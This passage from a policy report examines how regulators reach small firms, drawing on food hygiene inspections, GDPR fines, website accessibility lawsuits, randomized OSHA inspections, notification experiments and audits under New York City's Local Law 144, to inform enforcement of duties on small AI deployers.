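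Councils sort premises into five risk groups, from A (highest) to E (lowest), and visit the riskier ones more often. In April 2026, 56,020 checks were overdue, or 30.9% of those due. That means about 181,000 checks were due and councils had done about 125,000, or 21 for every 100 premises. This count excludes first visits to new businesses, and about 104,000 businesses registered during the year, many because of a change of owner. The share of premises visited was therefore probably well above 21%.

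The backlog is mostly in lower-risk premises. Under 2% of checks on A and B premises were overdue, compared with 27% for D and 50% for E. The BBC's *Delays in food hygiene inspections a 'serious public health issue'* reports that Emily Miles, then chief executive of the Food Standards Agency, blamed the delays on a long fall in council funding and a 15% drop in inspection staff over a decade. Staffing rose by 5.7% in the year to April 2026. The three countries have 1,582 filled full-time posts for food hygiene, or one for every 370 premises, while the US has one safety inspector for about every 7,300 workplaces.

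The high ratings may not depend on frequent inspection. Councils stopped most routine visits in 2020, and almost half of the checks due were still overdue in April 2024, yet the share of businesses rated 3 or better stayed at 97% throughout. This alone is weak evidence, because a business that nobody visits keeps its old rating, however dirty its kitchen becomes. But over the next two years councils cut the number of overdue checks from about 101,000 to 56,000, and the share still didn't fall, so most of the neglected businesses must have passed when an inspector came. Standards in low-risk premises seem to survive a few missed visits, at least while owners expect another visit eventually.

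Wales can be used to test the effect of publicity, because businesses there have had to display their food hygiene rating at the entrance since 2013. Northern Ireland has required the same since 2016. In England display is voluntary, although anyone can look up the rating online.

| | England | Wales | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display at the premises | Voluntary | Compulsory | Compulsory |
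| Rated 3 or better | 96.8% | 97.5% | 98.9% |
| Rated 5 | 77.8% | 75.2% | 83.3% |
| Checks overdue, April 2026 | 30.6% | 39.2% | 20.8% |

Poor ratings are about a fifth less common in Wales than in England (2.5% against 3.2%), even though Welsh councils are further behind with their checks. This fits the idea that businesses improve their hygiene to avoid displaying a poor rating. But Wales also has fewer top ratings, and it should have more if display raised standards generally. Northern Ireland does best on both measures and has the smallest backlog, so its results could be due as much to inspection as to display. At most, compulsory display seems to make poor ratings slightly less common, and it can't explain why nearly 97% of English businesses avoid them without it.

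Registration gives a council the address of each premises, so it can work out which are overdue for inspection, send someone, and go back if the first visit went badly. But a new café can open before anyone has inspected its kitchen. OnTheWight reports that the Isle of Wight's council regards this as a risk because new outlets need no prior approval or licence. Across the three countries, 36,057 premises, or 6%, had no rating in April 2026.

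The rules also help. An inspector can see in one visit whether the fridge is cold and the surfaces are clean, and can tell the owner what to fix. Fairman and Yapp found that many owners base their whole understanding of the law on what the inspector last asked for, which is less worrying if an inspector comes every few years. A business can also break some rules and still pass with a 3, whereas a single error was enough for a website to fail WebAIM's accessibility scan.

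Visits probably contribute most, because inspectors use them to teach as well as threaten, and the register makes them possible. Clear rules and a lenient pass mark explain some of the rest. Copying the whole system for AI would take a lot of people. Each food hygiene post accounts for about 80 checks of rated premises a year, in addition to first visits and complaints. At that pace, checking 21% of the EU's roughly 300,000 deployers with 10 or more staff in a year would take about 800 inspectors. They would first need to know which firms are deployers.

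### Data protection authorities

The GDPR is the closest of these laws to the AI Act, since it covers almost every business and much of what it requires happens out of sight. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, publishes their fines each year. The table in its *Clarity in action* (2026) adds up to 2,161 fines worth €1.16 billion for 2025, although another passage gives the total value as €1.15 billion. The table includes Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein as well as the EU, but these three countries barely change the totals.

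There was one fine for every 14,000 of the 30 million businesses. Even if every fine had gone to one of the 1.5 million firms with 10 or more staff, the fines would have reached only 0.14% of them. The real figure for those firms is lower, because public bodies, political parties and private individuals also receive fines. Among the Bulgarian cases the EDPB describes, a municipality and a state registry were each fined €2,556.

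Most of the money comes from a small share of the fines. Ireland and France together imposed 88 fines, which made up 4% of the total number but 88% of the total value.

| Country | Fines, 2025 | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
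| Romania | 102 | €437,000 | €4,300 |
| Slovakia | 542 | €469,000 | €870 |
| Sweden | 3 | €23,350 | €7,800 |

Slovakia imposed about 100 fines per million inhabitants and Sweden about 0.3. Differences in how firms behave can't explain the whole gap. The two countries' authorities also differ in their powers, their habits and what they consider worth a fine, so a firm with the same practices would face very different odds of being fined in each country.

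The EDPB breaks the fines down by country but not by recipient size, so any figure for the share that fell on small firms is a guess. In five countries (Austria, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia), which together account for 39% of all fines, the average fine was under €5,000. Authorities would rarely fine a large company so little for a serious violation, so many of the recipients were probably small firms, public bodies or individuals. Small firms could easily make up a third or more of the recipients. But because they are over 99% of businesses, a small firm would still be much less likely to be fined than a large one.

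Belonging to a larger corporate group can also raise a small firm's fine. A district court fined the Danish furniture retailer ILVA about €13,300, considering only the company's own turnover. After a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice, a higher court considered the whole group's turnover and raised the fine to about €200,700. The case ran from 2018 to 2025. A small subsidiary may therefore be unable to rely on its own modest turnover to limit an AI fine.

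More firms hear from an authority than are fined. In its second report on the GDPR, in 2024, the European Commission counted more than 100,000 complaints a year. If each concerned a different business and led to an inquiry, authorities would reach about 0.3% of businesses a year. The actual share is lower, because many complaints concern the same large companies and authorities settle or dismiss others without a full inquiry. The Commission also counted over 20,000 investigations that authorities had begun on their own initiative since 2018, or roughly 3,600 a year, about one for every 8,000 businesses.

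The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed staff at all 27 national authorities for a 2024 report on the reasons. Many said they were short-staffed and that complaints, some of them trivial, left little time for investigations they chose themselves. France's authority, one of the larger ones with about 300 staff, made just over 300 inspections in 2024 in a country with several million businesses. MLex's *EU privacy watchdogs tackle surge in AI-driven GDPR complaints* reported a considerable rise in complaints in 2025, a record year for many authorities. If AI makes complaints easier to write, more small firms may come to an authority's attention, but each case will also wait longer.

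Authorities can contact more firms by sending them all the same questions. In 2025, 32 authorities took part in a joint check on how organisations handle requests to erase personal data. Responses came from 764 organisations, about 24 per authority, ranging from small firms to large companies and public bodies. A questionnaire takes little effort to send, so this low number suggests that most of the work is in reading and following up the answers.

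### Lawsuits over inaccessible websites

In the United States, private plaintiffs do most of the enforcement of website accessibility. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids businesses open to the public from discriminating against disabled people, with no exemption for small businesses. A plaintiff who wins under the act gets a court order to fix the site, and the business pays the plaintiff's legal fees. Some states add damages, such as California's minimum of $4,000 per violation. Courts disagree about whether the act covers businesses that exist only online.

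UsableNet, a company that sells accessibility services, counted about 4,200 website accessibility lawsuits in federal and state courts in 2024, equal to 0.07% of the six million employers. Federal filings rose by about a quarter the following year. Plaintiffs mostly choose online shops, so the risk is several times higher for a firm that sells to the public on its website, and much lower for one whose site has only an address and some photographs. Lawyers also send letters demanding a settlement without filing a case, and nobody counts those reliably.

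About two-thirds of the 2024 defendants had less than $25 million in yearly revenue, but so do nearly all firms. If 3% of employers are above that line, the larger ones had a 0.8% chance of being sued and the smaller ones a 0.05% chance. The two-thirds share therefore doesn't show that plaintiffs target small firms, though lawyers for business often cite it as evidence that they do. Private plaintiffs sue many small firms, but only a tiny fraction of the total.

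A fairly small number of plaintiffs and law firms bring most of the cases. One blind plaintiff may sue dozens of companies in a year with nearly identical complaints. Lawyers can scan hundreds of sites with free software, and most of the sites will have errors. Defendants usually settle, since a settlement of several thousand dollars, or sometimes a few tens of thousands, costs less than a defence. Critics say these plaintiffs and lawyers are running a business and have little interest in access. Defenders answer that the government brings hardly any cases against small firms, so compliance would be close to voluntary without these lawsuits.

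The effect of lawsuits on the websites themselves is harder to establish. About four in ten of the federal cases in 2024 were against companies that had already faced a lawsuit of this kind. Some had presumably paid and changed little. Others may have fixed the original faults but added new ones in a redesign, or attracted a second law firm because they were known to settle. The share of the top million home pages that failed WebAIM's scan barely fell between 2019 and 2026, while plaintiffs filed tens of thousands of cases. But most of those sites were never sued and many have foreign owners, so the scan can't show whether the defendants' sites improved. Measuring the effect would require scanning the same sites before and after a lawsuit and comparing them with similar sites that weren't sued.

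Some firms tried to avoid liability by buying an accessibility widget, code marketed as automatically detecting and repairing a site's faults. The best-known widget comes from accessiBe. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, accused the company of falsely claiming that its tool could make any website comply with the WCAG standard. According to the FTC, the tool failed on basic parts of a page such as menus, headings, tables and images. The FTC also said accessiBe had presented paid reviews as independent. The company agreed to pay $1 million and to stop making such claims without evidence, and the FTC finalized the order in April.

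The widget must have looked like a sensible purchase to a small firm. It cost a few hundred dollars a year, and the owner had no way to check whether it worked. UsableNet, which sells a competing service, found that about a quarter of the 2024 lawsuits were against sites with a widget of some kind. The figure shows that a site with a widget can still be sued, but not whether widgets raise or lower the risk, because that depends on how many similar sites use them. Vendors will offer small deployers tools that promise automatic compliance with AI laws, and these customers will be no better at judging whether the tools work. The FTC needed only one case to deal with a claim that had misled thousands of firms, far more than it could have contacted individually.

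### The European Accessibility Act

The European Union exempted microenterprises that provide services from the accessibility act that took effect in June 2025. These are firms with fewer than 10 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. Only about 1.5 million of the EU's 30 million businesses have 10 or more staff, so the exemption removes roughly 95% of the firms an authority might otherwise have to look for. Customers of the smallest shops lose the act's protection, just as applicants to small firms lose protection under California's rules on automated decisions.

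There have been too few enforcement cases so far to estimate any rate. In July 2025 two French disability associations sent formal notices to four large grocery chains, Auchan, Carrefour, E.Leclerc and Picard, over their online shops, and went to court that autumn. They chose well-known chains whose websites matter to many disabled customers. In Germany, private lawyers began sending warning letters to small online shops within weeks of the law taking effect, before the 16 states' shared supervisory authority in Magdeburg was fully operational. Those letters went to firms that might pay quickly to avoid a dispute. Someone using these first cases to judge which businesses break the law would therefore reach quite different conclusions from the French and German ones.

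### Breach rates among the firms that enforcers choose

Official records have the same problem, because inspectors go where they expect to find violations, either because a worker complained or because the industry is dangerous. Maryland Occupational Safety and Health's *FY 2025 State OSHA Annual Report (SOAR)* states that inspectors found violations in more than 85% of enforcement inspections, but that figure doesn't measure the share of all Maryland workplaces that break safety law. Complaints can't account for most of the result, since 73% of Maryland's inspections were planned, but inspectorates choose planned targets by risk too.

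A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that a firm in breach is k times as likely to get an inspection as a firm that complies. If b is the share of all firms in breach and s is the share among inspected firms, then

s ÷ (1 − s) = k × b ÷ (1 − b).

With s at 85%, the left-hand side is 5.7. The true share of firms in breach then depends entirely on k.

| How much likelier an inspection is for a firm in breach (k) | True share in breach |
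|---|---|
| Equally likely (1) | 85% |
| 3 times | 65% |
| 10 times | 36% |
| 30 times | 16% |

The inspection record alone is not enough to estimate k. Good targeting makes k large, so an inspectorate that improves its targeting will report more violations per visit even if firms are behaving better. But if the worst firms are unregistered or keep no records, inspectors will rarely find them, k falls below 1 and the record makes firms look better than they are. Inspectors also miss breaches at the firms they visit, which is partly why Brehm and Hamilton estimated violations and detection together.

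Food hygiene suffers much less from this problem because councils eventually visit nearly everyone. Even if every one of the 6% of premises without a rating deserved less than a 3, about 91% of all premises would still be satisfactory or better. No other regime in this section covers enough firms for such a calculation. When a regulator reaches only 1% of firms, the compliance rate among the other 99% could be almost anything.

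Random audits are a partial remedy. The US Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of taxpayers as well as the ones it suspects, and uses the sample to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. An AI authority could do the same with a small part of its budget. Checking 100 randomly chosen deployers would estimate the breach rate to within about 10 percentage points, and checking 400 would estimate it to within about 5. But the authority would need a list of deployers to sample from, or a survey large enough to find them.

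## Experiments on what makes firms comply

Random selection can also show whether an inspection or a letter changes what a firm does. Since inspectors go where they expect trouble, inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, even if the inspections help. Injury rates also tend to fall on their own after a bad year, which can make a useless inspection look effective. If inspectors choose workplaces at random, the visited and unvisited groups should otherwise be alike, and any later difference probably comes from the visits.

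### Random inspections

Between 1996 and 2006 California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar eligible workplaces that the agency didn't choose. Levine (2012) told Congress that these firms had an average of 34 employees, about the size of the firm with the recruitment software. Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injury claims fell 26%. The decline lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

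The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, not from the logs employers must keep. Inspectors often make firms keep better logs, so the logs can show more injuries after a visit even if the workplace has become safer. An AI authority that judged its inspections by the incidents deployers report would have the same problem.

The inspections did no detectable harm to business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. Employment and payroll did not change significantly either. The estimated effect on sales was also close to zero, but too imprecise to rule out an 8% fall.

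The study is slightly weaker than a true randomised trial because the researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its targets, so they had to choose comparison firms by industry, region and size. A review by the US Department of Labor therefore rates the causal evidence as "moderate".

The same team later studied a federal programme in which OSHA used a lottery to choose among workplaces with high injury rates. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. The chosen workplaces had 3% fewer injuries that required time off work than the others over about four years. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result this large about 7% of the time, so it narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. About a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never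 inspected in that period, and about a quarter of the others were inspected later, which makes the effect look smaller.

The published article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a 9% reduction. It covers a longer period and probably adjusts more for workplaces where inspections didn't follow the lottery. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so preventing one serious injury cost roughly $1,400, or about $4,250 using the funder's more cautious estimate of 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection.

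If 2.4 injuries are 9% of the total, these workplaces averaged about 27 serious injuries in five years. Few small firms have that many, so the Californian results are the better guide to how small employers respond.

Johnson and colleagues also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same budget if it had used machine learning to find the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most injuries. These aren't always the workplaces with the worst records. Their article in The Regulatory Review, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), estimates that up to 16,000 fewer workers would have been injured over the decade. The method needs years of injury records for each workplace, and no authority has comparable records for AI deployers.

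### Press releases about violations

Unlike the two inspection studies, *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) measured how inspections affect firms that only hear about them. It used a change in OSHA's publicity policy. In 2009 the agency's headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. Local newspapers often covered these releases.

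Workplaces with penalties just above the cutoff should be much like those just below it, so the cutoff determines almost at random which ones get publicity. OSHA didn't announce the rule, so employers had little chance to negotiate their penalties down to avoid publicity. Johnson examined what inspectors later found at other nearby workplaces in the same sector.

The calculation appears in an earlier draft, Johnson (2017). Penalties just above the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by 26 percentage points. They also reduced violations at later inspections of workplaces within 5 km by 0.45 on average. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations per press release, a fall of 73% from an average of 2.4. As a check, Johnson looked at the years before 2009, when only two regions used the $40,000 cutoff, and found that violations fell at that cutoff only in those two regions.

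In the published version, Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The draft estimated "at least 40", counting only workplaces within 5 km. In slides for a talk, Johnson (2022) used a radius of 50 km, within which the average workplace improved three-quarters as much as if OSHA had inspected it. The wider radius includes many more workplaces, which probably explains most of the increase. The exact number is therefore less certain than the finding that a press release can improve compliance as much as dozens of inspections.

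Press releases had no effect on workplaces in other sectors, however close they were. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) found that they had more effect where local news outlets covered them and none where unions were weak. Johnson attributes this to employers fearing their workers' reaction more than bad publicity itself. Rejected job applicants don't know one another and have no union, so a press release about an employer's hiring software may have much less effect. Also, few small deployers will receive a fine large enough to make the news.

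Manwaring and Regan (2024) found that telling property taxpayers in Uganda about other people's tax behaviour reduced their own compliance, because they had overestimated how many others paid. Simple reminders about enforcement worked better. An AI authority might therefore do better to publicise its fines than to announce that most small firms ignore the law.

### Restaurant grade cards

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the county with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. They found that inspection scores rose, that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and that fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. The shift of customers to cleaner restaurants didn't fully explain the drop in illness, so the restaurants themselves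 seem to have improved their hygiene.

The study reported a 20% fall in hospital cases and became a standard example of how disclosure can change firms' behaviour. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that the fall disappears with better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so cases there would have dropped as it ended, even without the cards.

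The higher inspection scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens than the hospital figures would have been. An inspector who knows that one point separates an A from a B may round up, and a restaurant can learn to prepare for the inspection. The cards may still have improved hygiene somewhat, as compulsory display in Wales possibly did, but they are no longer good evidence that public grades prevent harm. A grade for a deployer's AI practices would be even harder to check, because nobody records the resulting harm the way hospitals record food poisoning.

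### Letters and emails to website owners

The closest test of contacting many small operators cheaply took place in Germany in 2019. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) looked for sites that used Google Analytics, a tool for measuring visitor traffic, without the setting that shortens visitors' IP addresses before Google stores them. German data protection authorities considered the setting compulsory under the GDPR, and a court had agreed. A program can reliably detect that the setting is missing, and the site's owner can usually fix the problem quickly.

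The fault appeared on 12.7% of about 1.3 million German sites. The researchers selected 4,594 owners, most of them businesses or individuals, and did not contact about one in eight, who served as a control group. The others received a letter or an email from a private citizen, a university computer science group or a university law group. The message described the fault as a privacy problem, as a breach of the GDPR, or as a breach that could lead to a fine, though none of the senders could impose one. Owners who hadn't fixed the fault after about a month received a reminder.

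| Group | Fixed before the reminder | Fixed after two months |
|---|---|---|
| No message (control) | 7% | 9% |
| Any message | 41% | 57% |
| Email | 34% | 49% |
| Letter | 44% | 60% |
| From computer scientists | 39% | 54% |
| From a private citizen | 40% | 56% |
| From legal scholars | 45% | 60% |
| Privacy problem | 30% | 45% |
| Breach of the GDPR | 43% | 58% |
| Breach, with possible fine | 50% | 66% |

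The most effective combination was a letter from the law group that mentioned fines, after which 76.3% of owners fixed the fault. The least effective was an email from the computer scientists about privacy, at 33.9%, which was well above the control group's 9.2%. The first column is more reliable for comparing messages, because the researchers mistakenly mentioned fines in all the law group's reminder letters.

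Owners who received letters were about 51 percentage points more likely to fix the fault than the control group. That amounts to roughly 1,350 extra repairs for about €5,000 in postage, or less than €4 each. The cost excludes the labour of three researchers, who visited every site to find the owner's address. Seven months after the study, only 3.5% of the repaired sites had the fault again.

The sample probably makes letters look more effective than they are. Maass and colleagues left out sites without the contact details that German law requires, and owners who ignore that rule may ignore letters too. German firms also have a particular reason to worry about legal letters, because a competitor can send them a formal warning and charge them for it. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) also describes mixed results from an earlier trial by Stock and colleagues that used letters, phone calls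 and social media.

A much larger campaign had almost no effect. *Comparing Large-Scale Privacy and Security Notifications*, by Utz, Michels and colleagues, covered more than 115,000 websites with any of four privacy faults, such as a missing privacy policy or tracking cookies without a consent notice. Automated emails about the faults went out in late 2021. A week later, the share of emailed sites that still had a given fault was at most 1.4 percentage points lower than in the control group, and the differences stayed small over the following weeks. Mentioning fines in the emails made no detectable difference.

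Poor delivery explains only part of this. For 45% of the sites, no email reached the recipient's mail server. Even if the whole 1.4-point effect came from the other 55%, the effect among them would be only about 2.5 points (1.4 ÷ 0.555). Spam filters probably stopped many more messages. Fixing the faults also took more than changing a single setting, and some recipients wrongly believed that the law didn't apply to them. Recipients would take an authority's email more seriously than a university's, but it would still have to get through the filters and look genuine.

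The content of the demand also matters, because a firm told about several faults can fix some of them and remain in breach. Utz and colleagues describe a campaign by noyb, an Austrian privacy group, which wrote to more than 500 companies about their cookie notices and prepared to file complaints against them. Within 30 days the companies had fixed 42% of the violations, but 82% still had at least one.

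### Income that someone else reports

A letter works best when the sender already knows about the fault. Tax authorities often do, because employers and banks tell them what people earn. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) measured how much this matters with an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent random members of both groups letters threatening an audit.

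Kleven and colleagues found that Danes evaded tax on only 0.3% of the income that third parties had reported, but on 37% of the income they reported themselves. Since third parties reported 95% of all income, overall evasion was about 2% (0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 37%). Their NBER paper, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, attributes this low rate more to the difficulty of cheating than to moral reluctance.

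Audits and threatening letters still led people to declare more of the income that only they could report. Audits had this effect the following year, and Kleven and colleagues found that letters had a larger effect when they stated a higher chance of an audit.

The taxpayers were individuals, not firms, and those with a lot of self-reported income, such as the self-employed, may differ from employees in other ways. Even a thorough audit can miss undeclared cash, so the true evasion rate may be above 37%. But these problems are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

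Most deployer duties resemble self-reported income. If a market surveillance authority asks the 30-person firm whether someone competent reviews the software's scores, it has only the firm's answer to go on. A second record would make a false answer riskier. For example, a software vendor could report which customers have switched on applicant ranking, much as an employer reports wages. The vendor's records might also show that the manager opened none of the low-ranked applications, though they couldn't show how carefully the manager considered any that were opened.

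### Judging the rival accounts

The German letters are the strongest evidence for the ignorance account. Of the notified owners who answered a survey, only 12.7% had known that their site lacked the setting, and about a fifth hadn't known that it used Google Analytics at all. In the first month, a message that mentioned only privacy raised the repair rate from 7% to 30%. Citing the GDPR added 13 points, and mentioning fines added another 6 or 7. More than half of the full effect therefore came from a message that didn't mention the law, although some owners may have read a legal threat into it.

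The deterrence model explains the rest of the German effect fairly well, and it explains the effect of the Danish letters better than any other account. But the German repair cost almost nothing, so even a tiny expected fine should have persuaded every owner who read the message. About four in ten owners still hadn't fixed the fault after two months. Some never saw the message and others distrusted it, but the model can't explain why an owner would believe the message and do nothing.

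Lack of capacity may explain some of these cases. Among 54 survey respondents who hadn't fixed the fault, 20 said they didn't know how, and 22 said they had been unaware of it, despite having been sent a message about it. These are small numbers from volunteers. About two-thirds of the owners who did fix the fault had used the researchers' free online checker. But everyone who received a message also received the link to the checker, so the trial can't show whether it helped. In an earlier trial by Çetin and colleagues, a similar tool made no significant difference.

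The mistaken reminders happened to test one idea from responsive regulation, that regulators should start gently and then apply more pressure. Some owners had first received a law group letter that didn't mention fines and then a reminder that did. About 30% of them fixed the fault after the reminder, compared with 45% of those whose letters had mentioned fines both times, so starting gently didn't help. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the researchers hadn't planned the comparison, the senders had no real penalty to escalate to, and some recipients may have recognised the letterhead and not read the second letter closely.

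In Johnson's study, reputation mattered where workers had the power to act on what they read. The inspection studies can't separate the possible reasons for compliance, because a visit gives an employer information as well as a reason to fear penalties. Levine suggested that compliance could have improved because employers fixed the problems behind their violations, learned from the inspector or became more aware of safety.

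Together, the experiments suggest that many small operators will fix a specific fault that is cheap to fix once a sender they believe tells them about it. Legal consequences also increase compliance, but by less. When nobody else records their conduct, operators comply more under the threat of an audit, but still much less reliably than when a third party reports it.

### Limits for AI duties

The more convincing experiments each had a countable outcome. Insurers recorded injuries, and a program checked the German websites four times a day. Researchers could test letters about Colorado's public notice similarly, by counting how many employers post one, but they would first need to know which employers use ranking software. The German researchers wrote only to owners whose sites had the fault. An AI authority would also write to many firms with nothing to fix, and some firms that did have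 something to fix would assume the letter wasn't meant for them.

Good human oversight is much harder to measure. After a letter about Article 26, a firm might name the hiring manager as its overseer in a policy document and change nothing else. Researchers who counted such documents would record this as a success. It would be better for them to insert some plainly wrong scores into the software and record how many the manager corrects, but they would need the firm or its vendor to cooperate. Managers who knew about the test would also be more careful than usual.

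Complying with an oversight duty also takes more work. The German owners had to change one setting once, and had little reason not to. Oversight takes staff time with every vacancy, so the same letter would probably have less effect, and for less time. Of the German owners who complied, 36% removed Google Analytics altogether, often because they no longer looked at its figures. Some small deployers might likewise switch off a ranking feature they hardly use, which would end the duty without anyone having to judge the quality of their oversight.

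## First evidence from rules on AI deployers

New York City has the longest record of regulating employers that use AI built by someone else. It began enforcing Local Law 144, its law on hiring software, on 5 July 2023, nineteen months before the first duties of the EU's AI Act took effect. Researchers have since searched employers' websites for the documents the law requires, and state auditors have checked how the city enforces it.

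### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend job applicants or candidates for promotion. A tool is covered only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law sets no minimum employer size, so it would apply to a 30-person firm hiring for an office in the city.

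The city's final rule limits "substantially assist or replace" to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. The law probably applies if the firm's manager reads only the ten applications that the software ranks highest, because the ranking alone eliminates everyone else. The same software probably isn't covered if the manager looks through every application and gives experience more weight than the ranking.

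The audit compares how applicants of different sexes, races and ethnicities fare. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". In one of the city's examples, the tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group scoring above the median. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and go on using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

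A small employer could hardly produce a meaningful audit from its own records. The audit must also cover 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. A firm with 200 applicants a year would have about 14 people in each group on average, and far fewer in some. The city therefore allows audits that pool data from several employers using the same tool. An employer may rely on pooled data if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Auditors can use test data if there isn't enough real data. The vendor is best placed to organise the audit, but the employer is legally responsible for it.

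The employer must post a summary of the audit and the date it began using the tool on its website. At least 10 business days before using the tool on applicants who live in the city, it must also tell them about the tool and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough.

A first violation carries a fine of up to $500, and later ones carry fines of $500 to $1,500. Each day of unlawful use and each failure to notify a candidate counts as a separate violation. If all 200 of the small firm's applicants lived in the city and none received a notice, the firm could in theory owe almost $300,000. A fine that large is enough to deter most small firms if they expect the city to impose it.

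### Employers that posted audits

Very few employers posted anything at first. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found five companies with public results after searching and asking lawyers and auditors for tips. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, and the researchers then checked their findings.

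| Employers | Number searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in the city | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without openings in the city | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers emailed to applicants. They could also have missed documents posted somewhere obscure. When Consumer Reports later emailed the employers, two of the 26 that replied supplied audits that the students hadn't found.

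The 5% is probably still too high for employers in general, because Wright and colleagues deliberately included some that they already knew had posted audits. They added 14 of these, found in an earlier search, to a list of 511 employers and drew the 391 at random from it, so the sample should contain about 11 of them (14 × 391 ÷ 511). Without those 11, only about 7 of 380 employers had posted an audit, or 2%. This correction is rough, since some of the 11 might have been on the list anyway.

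Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for much longer and reached a similar figure for large companies. Over about 18 months, six researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. By November 2024 they had collected 44 reports from 31 organisations, some of them vendors.

Employers that complied once didn't always comply again. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool. The reports also often lacked required information. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date the employer started using the tool.

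Some audits had little connection with how the employer hired people. One auditor tested a tool using scores from a random number generator. Several employers that used the same vendor's tools posted partly identical results, apparently from the same analysis. The city allows pooled data, so this may be lawful, but applicants can't tell whether the results describe the employer they are applying to. For a small firm, a shared audit may be the only realistic option.

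### Null compliance

Wright and colleagues explain that the student search can't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it and outsiders can't check the decision. A missing audit may or may not be a breach, a situation they call "null compliance".

Someone who searches an employer's website and finds no audit can't tell why. The employer may not use hiring AI, or may use it in a way that the law doesn't cover. It may never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it has decided not to publish. It may also have posted the audit where nobody can find it.

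The compliance rate therefore depends on how many employers the law covered, which nobody knows. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit. If the law covered half of the 267, about 10% of covered employers had complied with the posting duty; if it covered a quarter, 21% had; and if it covered only those 14, all of them had.

Of the 26 employers that answered Consumer Reports, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply. Some of the 23 were no doubt right, especially since the city's definition leaves out any tool whose score counts for less than some other factor. But employers also have a strong reason to conclude this, because they then don't need an audit or a notice.

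Publishing an audit can also be risky. A ratio below 0.8 gives a rejected applicant's lawyer a reason to look more closely, and a discrimination case could cost far more than the city's fines. In a companion study that Wright and colleagues describe, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. All but nine of the 386 ratios in the reports the students found were 0.8 or higher, as one would expect if employers hid bad results. But 53% of the audits in the larger collection had at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers evidently do publish unfavourable results.

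Neither study reports results by firm size, and their samples provide little direct evidence about small employers. Wright and colleagues drew most of their sample from firms that had hired Cornell graduates and from the country's top internship providers. Such firms usually have lawyers and a human resources department, so they are more likely than a small firm to know the law and be able to pay for an audit. They are also more likely to use ranking software, because they receive more applications. A low posting rate among small firms could reflect either less compliance or less use of covered tools.

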